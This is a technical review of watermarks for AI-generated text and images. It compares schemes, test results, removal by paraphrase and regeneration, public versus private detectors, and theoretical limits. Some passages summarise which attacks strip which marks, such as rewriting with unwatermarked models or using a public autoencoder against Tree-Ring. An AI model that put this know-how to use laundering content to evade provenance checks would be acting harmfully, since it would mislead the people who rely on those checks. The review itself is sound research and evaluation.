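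SemStamp, an early scheme of this type, uses the previous sentence to decide which region is right for the next one. It therefore has the same weakness as the green list, but with sentences instead of words. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) observed in *AliMark* that general-purpose language models usually change the number of sentences when they paraphrase a text, splitting some and merging others. Any sentence whose predecessor has changed may then fall in the wrong region. In their test, such rewriting cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Randomly deleting a fifth of the sentences, with no rewording, cut it to around 50%.

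AliMark avoids linking neighbouring sentences. It turns each sentence into eight bits, each recording which side of a secret dividing plane the sentence lies on. The key also includes a long secret sequence of bits. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software keeps one whose bits best match the next eight in the sequence. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, one candidate in 256 would match perfectly, so the best of the 64 would usually match seven of the eight bits. The detector lines up the text's bits with the secret sequence, allowing for missing or extra sentences. It also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in the middle, in case the paraphrase split or merged sentences.

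Li and colleagues tested this on 12-sentence texts from OPT-1.3B at a false-positive rate of 1%. On prompts from a collection of book summaries, the detector caught all unaltered texts, about 94% to 95% after sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, and 56% to 60% after two kinds of whole-text paraphrase. On ordinary web text, it caught only 36% to 37% after whole-text paraphrase. Using 8 candidates per sentence instead of 64 lowered one of the whole-text results on book summaries from 67% to 30%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

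SAMark's watermark does not depend on sentence order, so shuffling the sentences does not weaken it. For each answer, the software randomly picks one side of each of two secret dividing planes and favours sentences that lie on those sides throughout. The detector works out the chosen sides by majority vote. In tests with Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, Huo and colleagues report 98% detection on unaltered book-summary continuations and 88% after demanding whole-paragraph rewriting, at a false-positive rate of 1%. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 10% in the same test. SAMark did less well on web text, with 94.5% detection before rewriting and 77% after.

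Sentence-level schemes such as SAMark require more computation. SAMark generates about 47 tokens for each one it keeps, and takes about 0.22 seconds per token, compared with about 0.04 for the green list and SynthID-Text. The true gap is probably larger, since the researchers ran the sentence-level schemes on software designed for efficient sampling and the others on a standard library. A provider serving millions of people would notice that much extra computation, whereas Anthropic describes the effect of Claude's mark on speed as negligible.

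The effect on quality is harder to judge. Picking sentences only for their score makes the text repetitive. Without SAMark's filters for variety, 29% of its four-word sequences were repeats, and a judging model rated the unmarked text better in 59% of comparisons and the marked text better in 33%. With the filters, the model chose SAMark's text in 48% of comparisons and the unmarked text in 45%. Its results on web text conflict. It rated SAMark's text better than unmarked text in 82% of direct comparisons, but placed SAMark lower when it ranked all the methods together.

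### What a common test adds

*SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) presents the newest comparison, which covers 14 schemes, including AliMark and SAMark, and also proposes its own scheme. Its key is a single secret direction in the embedding space. The software adds up the embeddings of the sentences so far, then chooses from 64 candidates the next sentence that turns the total furthest towards the secret direction. In one variant, the first sentence determines whether the software aims for that direction or its opposite. Deleting some sentences weakens the total only gradually, and reordering them doesn't change it.

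The test used 500 news texts and three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. These results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, show the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Scheme | Unaltered | Whole-text paraphrase by a specialised model | Whole-text rewrite by a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6 | 45.4 | 10.6 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8 | 19.2 | 11.2 |
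| Gumbel-max | 99.8 | 34.0 | 7.4 |
| AliMark | 99.4 | 47.4 | 37.0 |
| SAMark | 86.2 | 69.5 | 60.2 |
| SemField (two-way variant) | 99.6 | 85.8 | 76.0 |

The gap between the first three rows and the last three is wide enough to trust the broad finding that, after a thorough rewrite, a mark in sentence meaning leaves far more evidence than a mark in single words. The finer ranking is less certain because, as with TextSeal and SynthID-Text, each team finds its own method ahead, and results differ widely even for shared baselines. Both AliMark's and SemField's tests applied the green-list watermark to OPT-1.3B and used the same sentence-by-sentence paraphraser on text from the same web corpus. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Li and colleagues detected none of the paraphrased texts, while Gumma and colleagues detected 80%. WaterPark and *Signature vs. Substance* also found a good deal of the green-list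 mark after paraphrase, so the zero looks like the outlier. Results on quality differ too. In AliMark's own test, its text was about as natural as unmarked output, but in SemField's test on Qwen3, it was twice as hard for another model to predict as human writing, which suggests odd phrasing.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also lenient. After the large-model rewrite, texts marked with the two-way variant of SemField scored 3.2 to 3.4 on average, depending on the model. By the paper's formula, about one unmarked text in a thousand scores that high. A university that checked 10,000 human essays at this level would wrongly flag about ten, and a stricter threshold of 4 would miss most of the rewritten texts. The formula may also underestimate false positives. The 1% threshold is about 2.58 by the formula but about 2.8 on the test texts, which suggests that unmarked news stories reach high scores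 about twice as often as predicted, though that estimate rests on only about five texts out of 500. One possible reason is that the formula assumes a fresh random key for each document, whereas a provider would use one key on many documents with similar subjects.

Two other semantic designs from 2026 aim to reduce computation or loss of text quality. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) combines the meaning of individual tokens with that of their context. It reports particular robustness to translation and less computation than other semantic schemes, though text quality is competitive only at lower watermark strength. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) groups meanings into clusters and describes its method as distortion-free. In its tests, the method outperformed standard word-level watermarks across a range of paraphrase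 strengths.

### Were the tests aimed at the defence?

A test is adaptive if the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. The paraphrase results above do not come from adaptive tests. In SemField's test, the rewriting models had the marked text but not the key or the detector. WaterPark assumes an attacker who can collect marked and unmarked samples but cannot query the detector. AliMark and SAMark were tested against general-purpose paraphrasers not adjusted to defeat them. Li and colleagues come closest to an adaptive test. They insert, delete and reorder sentences, which probes a known weakness of such schemes, but they choose the sentences at random.

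The 76% for SemField and 88% for SAMark are therefore survival rates under ordinary rewriting. Someone who understood the scheme could always fall back on ordinary rewriting, so an attack aimed at the mark should do at least as well, and nobody can tell from these results how much better. SemStamp is a warning here. Its designers presented it as robust to paraphrase, and it lost most of its detection rate to paraphrasers that merely changed where sentences ended. (Whether any mark could withstand every change that preserves quality is a separate, theoretical question.)

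How easily a watermark can be removed also depends on who can use the detector. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that a free public checker would let people keep changing a text until the result came back negative. This is an argument for limiting access, as Anthropic does. A provider could instead allow everyone a few checks, which would slow down evasion more than it would hinder a student defending a single essay.

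### Is a removable mark worth having?

Goedecke claims that text marks will always be trivial to remove. He says a mark made of look-alike characters, such as unusual spaces, disappears once ordinary characters replace them. A mark in the choice of words lasts longer, but even a fairly weak model without a watermark can paraphrase it away. The EU's Code of Practice asks for marks that are difficult to separate from the content, and in his view no text watermark can meet that requirement. The test results support him on the schemes now in use. In SemField's three tests, detection of SynthID-Text, on which Claude's mark is based, fell to between 5% and 11% after the large-model rewrite.

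Anthropic replies that when someone has replaced every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a fair point when a person rewrites a draft by hand, but not when a second model does it, because a machine has then chosen all the words in both versions. If the second model watermarks its output, the text ends up with that mark instead, and the second model's provider could find it. But open models without a watermark are easy to get, and as long as they can write a decent paraphrase, people will be able to use them to remove a watermark without adding another.

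The usual defence of text watermarks, that most people won't bother to remove them, depends on how much AI text stays unaltered, and nobody in this dispute offers a measurement of that. Huo and colleagues and Gumma and colleagues both assert that people rarely use AI text as it comes, but they give no figures, and the claim supports the need for their own methods, which are meant for altered text. The share of unaltered text makes a large difference to detection. textGrain's reported detection rates are 80% for unedited passages and 17% after a quarter of the words change. If every edited text were changed that much, a detector with those rates would catch 74% of texts when nine in ten were unedited, and 23% when only one in ten were.

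There is certainly demand for removal. Developers released removal tools within days of Anthropic announcing Claude's watermark, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026). It is less clear that the tools worked. Claude's text watermark doesn't use metadata or hidden characters, but many of the tools stripped only those, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). The article also reported that nobody could verify the tools' claims without a public detector.

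Critics and defenders of text watermarks are both right, but about different uses. A mark that anyone can paraphrase away won't stop a disinformation campaign or a determined cheat. It can still help a provider keep its own model's output out of its training data, or help a researcher estimate how much of a website came from a given model, because most people who produced that text had no reason to hide where it came from. Missing one text matters little for these uses, and pooling many texts makes up for a weak signal in each.

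The ease of removing a watermark does the most harm when detection is used to discipline students. The detector will mostly flag students who didn't try to hide anything, including some who wrote an essay themselves and had a model translate it, and will mostly miss those who laundered their essays. Better semantic marks would narrow this difference, but they require many times as much computation, and none of the three large deployments is known to use one.

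## Do image watermarks survive when a model redraws the picture?

Regenerating a picture is roughly like paraphrasing a text. The model keeps the people, layout and colours but replaces the fine detail. A watermark in that detail tends to disappear, while one that helped shape the whole picture is more likely to survive.

### The main families

The oldest invisible watermarks follow a fixed formula. Software splits the picture into coarse and fine patterns, much as JPEG compression does, and slightly strengthens or weakens some of them to encode a message in bits. According to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), such marks became popular again because Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, used them. The paper is Google DeepMind's own account of the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated pictures.

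Learned marks replace the formula with two neural networks trained together. An encoder hides a message by making small changes to a picture, and a detector is trained to read it back. During training, software compresses, crops or recolours the pictures before the detector reads them, so the encoder learns to hide messages that survive such changes. RivaGAN and StegaStamp are research examples. StegaStamp is designed to survive printing and photographing, and makes larger changes to the picture. SynthID-Image also uses an encoder and a detector, and adds its mark to finished pictures.

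Other schemes add the mark while the generator makes the picture. Many generators first compose a picture in a compressed form, then use a final network to turn it into pixels. Stable Signature retrains this final network so that every picture it produces carries the message.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of that starting noise, which influences the whole picture. To find the rings, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise. Gaussian Shading, a later scheme, uses the message to choose which part of the bell curve each number in the starting noise comes from. Together, the numbers still look like ordinary random noise.

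### How matching bits become a verdict

Many of these marks carry a message of 30 to a few hundred bits. Bit accuracy is the share of those bits that the detector reads correctly. As with the green tokens of a text watermark, about half the bits in an unmarked picture match by chance, so a picture counts as marked only if clearly more than half match. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires at least 23 of 32 bits to match, which happens by chance in about 1% of unmarked pictures.

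That is a bit accuracy of 72%. A 256-bit message needs only about 58% for the same false-positive rate, because the share of bits that match by chance varies less in a longer message. Longer messages can therefore lose a larger share of their bits and still be detected.

Recovering the whole message, which might identify the model or the customer, is much harder than detecting a mark. If a detector reads each of 136 bits with 99% accuracy and the errors are independent, it gets the entire message right only about a quarter of the time. Providers can add redundancy to make up for this. SynthID-Image produces one score for whether there is a mark and a separate set of outputs for the message.

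The false-positive calculation assumes that the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin tosses, which is not quite true. Gowal and colleagues therefore set their threshold by running the detector on many real unmarked pictures. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption for one scheme on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits failed a statistical test for fair coins, but detection rates were nearly the same with or without the assumption when the false-positive rate was 1% or lower. That sample is too small to show whether the assumption still holds at a false-positive rate of one in a million, which matters to a service checking much of the web.

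### Everyday changes

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of their watermark that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday changes, such as compression, noise, colour filters, overlaid text and rotation. The table gives the percentage of watermarked pictures that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Scheme | Changes of random strength | Changes at their most severe | Severe changes of geometry only |
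|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98 | 99.7 | 99.97 |
| WAM | 91 | 83 | 76 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89 | 77 | 52 |
| StegaStamp | 72 | 67 | 16 |
| InvisMark | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Every scheme in the table detected the watermark in nearly all unaltered pictures. SynthID-O leads partly because Google's team chose the 30 changes and had built the watermark with changes like these in mind, while the rival schemes were used as their own developers had trained them. Still, SynthID-O is the closest here to a deployed system with published detection rates, and those rates are very high for compression, cropping and filters.

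Other tests confirm the weakness suggested by the last column. Turning a picture moves the signal away from the places where a learned detector looks for it. *WARP*, which compares 32 research schemes under 34 kinds of alteration, found that most modern marks tolerate moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. But rotation by, say, 30 degrees defeated many marks that had held up well against everything else. Schemes that first estimate the rotation or crop did better. Marks based on a fixed formula mostly did badly, and some were close to unreadable after anything beyond mild compression.

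### What regeneration does to each family

Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) found that regeneration removed 98% of RivaGAN marks. The redrawn pictures stayed close to the originals, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity, above 30 decibels. At 30 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 3% of the full brightness range. StegaStamp marks were much harder to remove, requiring heavier regeneration that reduced image quality more.

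StegaStamp resists removal, but it alters the picture more than RivaGAN does. A picture with a RivaGAN mark has a PSNR of about 40.6 decibels, so a typical pixel shifts by about 1%. With a StegaStamp mark, the PSNR is 28.5 decibels, a shift of nearly 4%. By this measure, adding a StegaStamp mark damages a picture more than regenerating a RivaGAN picture did. Blur barely lowers PSNR, though, and some of the redrawn pictures looked blurred.

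*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for research watermarks, compared one scheme from each of three families under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of marked pictures detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strengths tested. The figure in brackets is the loss of image quality, which combines several measures. Each measure is scaled so that about a tenth of all altered pictures in the study fall below 0.1 and about a tenth above 0.9.

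| Change | StegaStamp | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.8 (0.26) | 79 (0.28) | 93 (0.28) |
| Cropping and resizing | 54 (0.45) | 99.5 (0.46) | 33 (0.46) |
| Rotation | 36 (0.62) | 59 (0.65) | 38 (0.65) |
| One regeneration | 94 (0.33) | 0.1 (0.30) | 61 (0.32) |
| Four regenerations in a row | 91 (0.48) | 0.0 (0.44) | 44 (0.47) |

A single regeneration reduced image quality only slightly more than compression did and much less than rotation did, yet it removed Stable Signature completely. This is because Stable Signature depends on the network that turns the composed picture into pixels, and a redrawn picture gets its pixels from a different network that wasn't trained to embed the message. Building a mark into the generator therefore doesn't protect the mark from redrawing if it affects only the last step of generation.

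Tree-Ring did better than Stable Signature but worse than its reputation suggested. Zhao and colleagues had found it resilient to regeneration and recommended marks of its kind over faint pixel signals, but *WAVES* directly contradicts that finding. The disagreement may come partly from the thresholds, since Zhao and colleagues generally accepted a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in *WAVES*.

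The 94% for StegaStamp also needs careful reading because the *WAVES* tests, like most of the paraphrase tests on text, assumed an adversary who didn't know which watermark was in use. Attackers who targeted particular marks did far better in "Erasing the Invisible", a public challenge at NeurIPS 2024. The team that came fifth of 65 participants reports in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) that it removed the marks from all 150 test pictures with a quality-loss score of 0.130. The winners conclude in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) that determined attackers can remove very different kinds of mark while preserving visible quality. *Image Watermarks are Removable using Controllable Regeneration from Clean Noise* (ICLR 2025) also reports removing state-of-the-art marks, with pictures closer to the originals than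 those from earlier regeneration methods.

*WARP* updates the comparison to 2026 with newer marks and image generators, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The most damaging kinds of regeneration pushed detection towards zero for the vast majority of the 26 schemes that add a mark to a finished picture. Using larger pictures helped only a little against regeneration. It helped more against compression, because detectors shrink a large picture before reading it, which averages out the damage. At one level of JPEG compression, the share of misread bits fell from 20% in pictures 299 pixels wide to 7% in pictures 2,040 pixels wide. After regeneration, it fell only from 37% to 31%; random guessing would give 50%.

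The quality of the redrawn pictures depends on how it is measured. Automated measures that score each picture on its own gave the most damaging kinds of regeneration some of the highest scores in the study, in some cases above the marked originals. A measure that compares each redrawn picture with its original showed a substantial difference. Someone who wants an attractive illustration may therefore lose nothing by regenerating it, but passing off a particular photograph requires faces, lettering on signs and other small details to stay the same, and a model that invents detail can't guarantee that.

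Two schemes that put the mark in the starting noise, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better than marks added after generation. Abud and colleagues conclude that only marks built into generation reliably survive regeneration. That is too broad, given what happened to Stable Signature in *WAVES* and their own finding that METR, a starting-noise scheme with only 10 bits, was generally fragile. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a well-designed mark in the starting noise can survive regeneration aimed at watermarks in general.

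*Hidden in the Noise* (2024) offers an explanation for how a mark can survive redrawing. It reports that after pictures were regenerated up to 50 times, the detector still found the mark in the starting noise of a very large share of them. The similarity between the original noise and the noise recovered by the detector fell each time, but unrelated sets of random noise have almost no similarity, so even a faint resemblance is strong evidence of the mark. Suppose the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers. The correlation between two unrelated sets would typically be within about 0.008 of zero, so a remaining correlation of 0.05, though small, is more than six standard deviations from chance. Each round also changes the picture, and an adversary who keeps going will make it useless before removing the mark.

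### Visibility, capacity and robustness

A stronger watermark signal survives more changes but is easier to see, and a longer message leaves less room to protect each bit. Gowal and colleagues call this the main trade-off in designing a watermark. They say a robust watermark with a long message would be trivial to make if nobody minded seeing it.

Visibility is the hardest of the three to measure. Google's team showed raters 1,000 generated pictures, with and without each mark, and asked them to look for flaws. Each scheme received 10,000 ratings. StegaStamp added the most visible flaws and SynthID-O the fewest. Two other schemes scored well on automated measures but poorly with people, who noticed small flaws that the measures did not detect, so the PSNR figures above are best treated as a rough guide.

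A logo in two flat colours, a pencil sketch or a black-and-white photograph leaves little room for a hidden watermark, because small changes are easier to see there than in a busy street scene. Gowal and colleagues say that a provider can choose to leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

Watermarks with more bits are easier to detect in altered pictures, up to a point. In *WARP*, a 30-bit watermark called HiDDeN was detected in 82% of altered pictures at a false-positive rate of 10%, but in only 1% when the permitted rate was one in a hundred million. Detection fell far less for schemes with hundreds of bits. But ChunkySeal, which has 1,024 bits, was no more robust than the related PixelSeal, which has 256, because each of its bits was easier to flip.

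Better training has eased the trade-off for ordinary changes. In *WARP*, InvisMark reaches about 50 decibels, which means a typical pixel shifts by about 0.3%, yet its average result across the tests is still competitive with those of more visible marks. Starting-noise marks avoid most of the trade-off because they don't alter a finished picture. When Abud and colleagues compared marked and unmarked output from the same generators, automated quality scores differed by a few percent at most, in either direction.

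Google still chose to add its mark after generation, for reasons that Gowal and colleagues give and that are mostly practical. Google has many image models and keeps replacing them. Adding the mark afterwards lets one encoder and one detector serve every model, whereas a mark tied to one generator would need a new detector for each. Running generation backwards to find a mark is also slow, and a detector that checks pictures across the web has to run far more often than an encoder. Marks in the starting noise may also reduce the variety of a generator's output, which is difficult to test.

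This choice now affects a large share of AI-generated pictures. Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and that OpenAI, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs and Kakao had also adopted SynthID. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reports that since August 2026 Google has also let users switch off the visible mark on its AI content while keeping the invisible one. Viewers then have to rely on the hidden signal or any metadata left in the file.

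It therefore matters how well SynthID-Image survives regeneration, but there is little published evidence on this. Gowal and colleagues say they tested it against weak, off-the-shelf regeneration and made sure it was robust, but they give no detection rates. They report nothing comparable for stronger regeneration, and SynthID is not among the 32 schemes in *WARP*. It belongs to the family of schemes that did worst there, though probably few others in that family have had as much work put into them. The near-perfect figures for cropping and compression are little help in predicting whether it survives regeneration, since many research marks also did well on compression but failed when a model redrew the picture.

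A watermark that survives ordinary handling may be enough for pictures that nobody is trying to launder. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a study of files whose watermark and metadata disagree, notes that determined attackers can weaken a watermark, but that the signal persists through the recompression and format changes of normal editorial work.

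### Private and public detectors

An attacker's options depend partly on what the provider reveals. As with text, someone who can query a detector can check whether a change has worked, but someone who has its code can search directly for tiny changes that fool it. Gowal and colleagues consider a company that keeps the system in-house, sells it as a service, or releases it openly. Customers of a service can see the same picture with and without the mark, which makes attacks easier. The researchers say that an open detector is particularly easy to evade, and that its provider should worry more about people forging the mark on pictures that never had it.

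*WAVES* found that an attacker can weaken Tree-Ring's watermark using one public component, the network that the image generator uses to compress pictures. Tree-Ring's detector relies on the same network. Attacks using an exact copy of it cut average detection to 45%, with a quality loss of only 0.25. When the attacks used two similar but different networks, detection stayed at 89% and 93%. Detection of StegaStamp and Stable Signature, whose detectors were trained separately from the generator, fell by almost nothing in either case. *WAVES* advises companies not to build watermarked generators on publicly available components of this kind, a practice it says was common at the time.

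Google has kept its code private but opened its detector in stages. Kohli (2025), in *SynthID Detector*, announced a portal for checking content in May 2025, but in October 2025 only trusted testers could use the verification service. Google later extended image checks to anyone using its chatbot, as described in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The detector for images and videos was fully released worldwide on 7 October 2026, according to Romero (2026) in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*. It also covers models from other companies, and Apple's are due to follow.

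The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU, warns journalists that people have made tools they say remove SynthID marks. Now that the detector is open, anyone can test such a claim on a picture, which nobody could do with the removal tools for Claude's text watermark. The toolmakers can use the same test to improve their tools. Google can limit the number of checks and update the detector when a new attack appears. But it can't strengthen the marks in pictures that people have already published, so any weakness in an old encoder will last as long as those pictures circulate.

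A public detector also lets outsiders find its mistakes. Two weeks after the worldwide release, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Five images are too few to establish an error rate. But at the 0.1% false-positive rate used in the tests of SynthID-O, a million checks of ordinary photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand, and a politician could cite any one of those results to dismiss a genuine photograph as fake.

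## Could any watermark withstand every change that keeps the content useful?

Tests can show that existing watermarks fail but can't rule out a better one. In 2023, three research groups looked for limits that would hold for any detector, including ones nobody has built. Together, their results mean that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can survive every change that keeps content useful. How much this matters in practice depends on those assumptions.

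### Faint marks and random noise

Zhao and colleagues proved their limit for image watermarks that change a picture only slightly. They call a mark Δ-invisible if the marked picture lies within a distance Δ of the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If someone adds bell-curve noise to every pixel value, and the noise's standard deviation σ is large enough compared with Δ, even a detector with the key and a copy of the original can hardly tell a noisy marked picture from a noisy original.

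Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two sources are. It equals the largest gap any detector can achieve between its hit rate (the share of marked items it catches) and its false-positive rate. Suppose marked weather reports contain the word "overcast" 70% of the time and unmarked ones 50% of the time, and they differ in no other way. A detector that flags every report containing the word catches 70% of marked reports and wrongly flags 50% of unmarked ones. No detector can achieve a larger gap, so TV is 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no possible output in common.

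For the noisy pictures, TV is at most

2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. When σ equals Δ, this is 2 × 0.69 − 1, or about 0.38. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% then catches at most 9% of marked pictures. Doubling the noise lowers the maximum TV to about 0.20.

Later processing can't raise TV. If it could, a detector could apply the same processing and exceed the limit. So a generative model that works only from the noisy picture may produce a clean, convincing image, but it can't restore the lost evidence of the watermark.

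This guarantee can require an enormous amount of noise. A 512 by 512 picture with three colour values per pixel has 786,432 values. If the mark shifts a typical value by 1% of the brightness range, Δ is about 8.9 times the whole range, and noise of that size in every pixel would hide the picture. The full theorem also covers noise added to a compressed representation of the picture, where the mark may be much fainter. Real detectors are also weaker than the ideal one in the proof, and the one that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse than the best performance their bound allows. The theorem explains why redrawing works against faint marks, but it's a poor guide to how much noise is necessary.

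Zhao and colleagues also proved that if a model can restore an unmarked picture from noise, it can do nearly as well starting from the marked version. With σ equal to Δ, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for unmarked pictures rises to at most about 2.7% for marked ones. How well any model restores the unmarked picture is a separate, practical question.

The proof covers only marks that keep an image close to its unmarked original. A mark in a generator's starting noise can change the whole composition, so the proof doesn't apply to it. This fits the test results, in which some marks of that type survived redrawing much better than faint ones.

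### Why a strong watermark is impossible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit that applies wherever the mark sits. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously reducing quality, and weak if it only has to resist a specified set of changes. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of a marked essay, since another essay that would get the same grade is just as useful.

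The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether an altered answer is at least as good as the marked one.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

Under these conditions, an attacker can remove any watermark without loss of quality with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false-positive rate. For ε = 10%, that is 45%. The probability is halved because, in this version of the theorem, the second assumption covers only answers of at least median quality. If it also holds for weaker answers, the probability approaches 1 − ε. No attacker can do better, because the detector wrongly flags a share ε of unmarked answers. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

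The proof works because the random changes don't depend on the key. After enough of them, the answer no longer depends on the key either, and the detector flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text. A designer could treat a larger share of all good answers as marked, but that would raise the false-positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could grade the altered versions itself. This is plausible for a school essay, where a small mistake matters little, but less so for a medicine leaflet, where one wrong dose ruins the text and the attacker may not notice. In their own experiments, the main automatic judge missed some punctuation errors and incoherent phrases, so they had a second model check the text. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy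 Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrases were often poor, especially for translations, where few wordings fit. But its experiments were preliminary and followed the design of SemStamp's earlier tests, so they may understate what the best current models can do.

The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations. Zhang and colleagues reply that nobody can watermark such an answer either, because watermarking also requires many good answers to choose from. Their reply doesn't address whether small changes can turn one good answer into another without lowering the quality along the way. For example, two essays with opposite conclusions may both be excellent, but small changes may not be able to turn one into the other because every mixture of the two is mediocre.

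Even if a path exists, it may be very long. The number of changes an attacker needs grows with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of changes needed before the answer no longer depends on its starting point. The theorem sets no upper limit on the mixing time. In the experiments, the average z-score for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6, with a slight loss of quality according to a judging model. Text that no longer depended on the key would average about 0, so roughly a quarter of the signal was left. Zhang and colleagues expected longer runs to remove more of it.

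*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong enough adversary can write an unmarked answer, and so doesn't need the theorem. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that weaker attackers can succeed too. They used a small model to make their changes, and when that model had to write whole texts by itself, the judge strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 cases.

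### One text or many

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used total variation distance to compare human and machine text. They proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the earlier paraphrase tests, but here it compares machine texts with human ones. The formula follows from the definition of TV, which implies that at a false-positive rate f, the hit rate can't exceed f + TV or 100%, whichever is lower. Averaging this limit over all values of f gives the bound. With TV = 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

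Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark can push TV close to 1, because it deliberately makes machine text different from human text. Their bound therefore matters mainly for detecting text that has no watermark, or has lost most of it in a rewrite. They also assume that better models write more like people. To support this, they measured TV in a small artificial language and in GPT-2's output with the vocabulary merged into five groups, and found that it fell as models grew in both cases. Merging words can lower TV but not raise it, so the GPT-2 figures probably leave out much of what a detector could use. The researchers say the true TV is extremely hard to estimate.

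Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one text. If two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 as n grows. In the hardest cases, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts quadruples that number.

Suppose the detector's scores follow bell curves and the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 for a single text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognizes a machine source from one text only about 3% of the time. With 51 independent texts from the same source, it does so 90% of the time. If TV is 0.1, it needs about 206 texts to reach 90%. Texts that resemble one another add less evidence, and Chakraborty and colleagues prove a separate version of their result for that case.

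They also tested the idea by giving a simple detector two texts instead of one, which raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. The bell-curve model predicts only about 81%, so something else about the paired detector probably helped. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts still improved it. These gains help a platform that suspects an account with hundreds of posts, but they are little use to a teacher who has one essay, or ten essays of which the student wrote nine.

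The same arithmetic applies to a new type of watermark. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) have a generator produce N complete candidates and use a secret key to choose one by its meaning. They prove that for a single output the hit rate can't exceed N times the false-positive rate. With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can identify at most 3.2% of marked pictures. (This limit doesn't apply to word-level watermarks, which make a new choice at every token.) But evidence builds up quickly across several outputs. With 32 candidates, the AUROC rose from 0.920 for one picture to 1.000 for ten.

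### Codes that survive a limited amount of damage

A weak watermark can have its own guarantee. Christ and Gunn (2024) introduced the main tool for this, the pseudorandom code, in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can still read it after some damage. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can detect the redundancy, and the codewords look like random bits to anyone else with realistic computing power.

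The software marks a text by replacing the model's random draws with a codeword. In the simplest case, each token stands for one bit, and a 1 in the codeword makes the model more likely to pick a token that stands for 1. The finished text is a noisy copy of the codeword. Each answer uses a new codeword, so outsiders can't find a pattern even across many answers. This is a stronger guarantee than distortion-free sampling provides.

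In Christ and Gunn's construction, the key is a list of small groups of positions. Before any damage, every group in a codeword contains an even number of 1s, whereas only half the groups in random bits do. With ten positions per group, flipping 10% of the bits leaves about 55% of the groups even, which a detector can notice with a thousand groups. Flipping 30% leaves only 50.005% even, and the detector then needs more than a billion groups. Smaller groups keep more of the signal but make the key easier to discover. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note that the most robust version of one image watermark uses groups of three, which are small enough for an outsider to find by search.

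Christ and Gunn proved that their text watermark survives random substitution of any fixed share of the bits below half. With an extra condition on how varied the text is, it also survives random deletion of any fixed share of the bits. Both results require enough unpredictable text to remain. When the share of bits substituted or deleted is high, that may take far more text than anyone would write.

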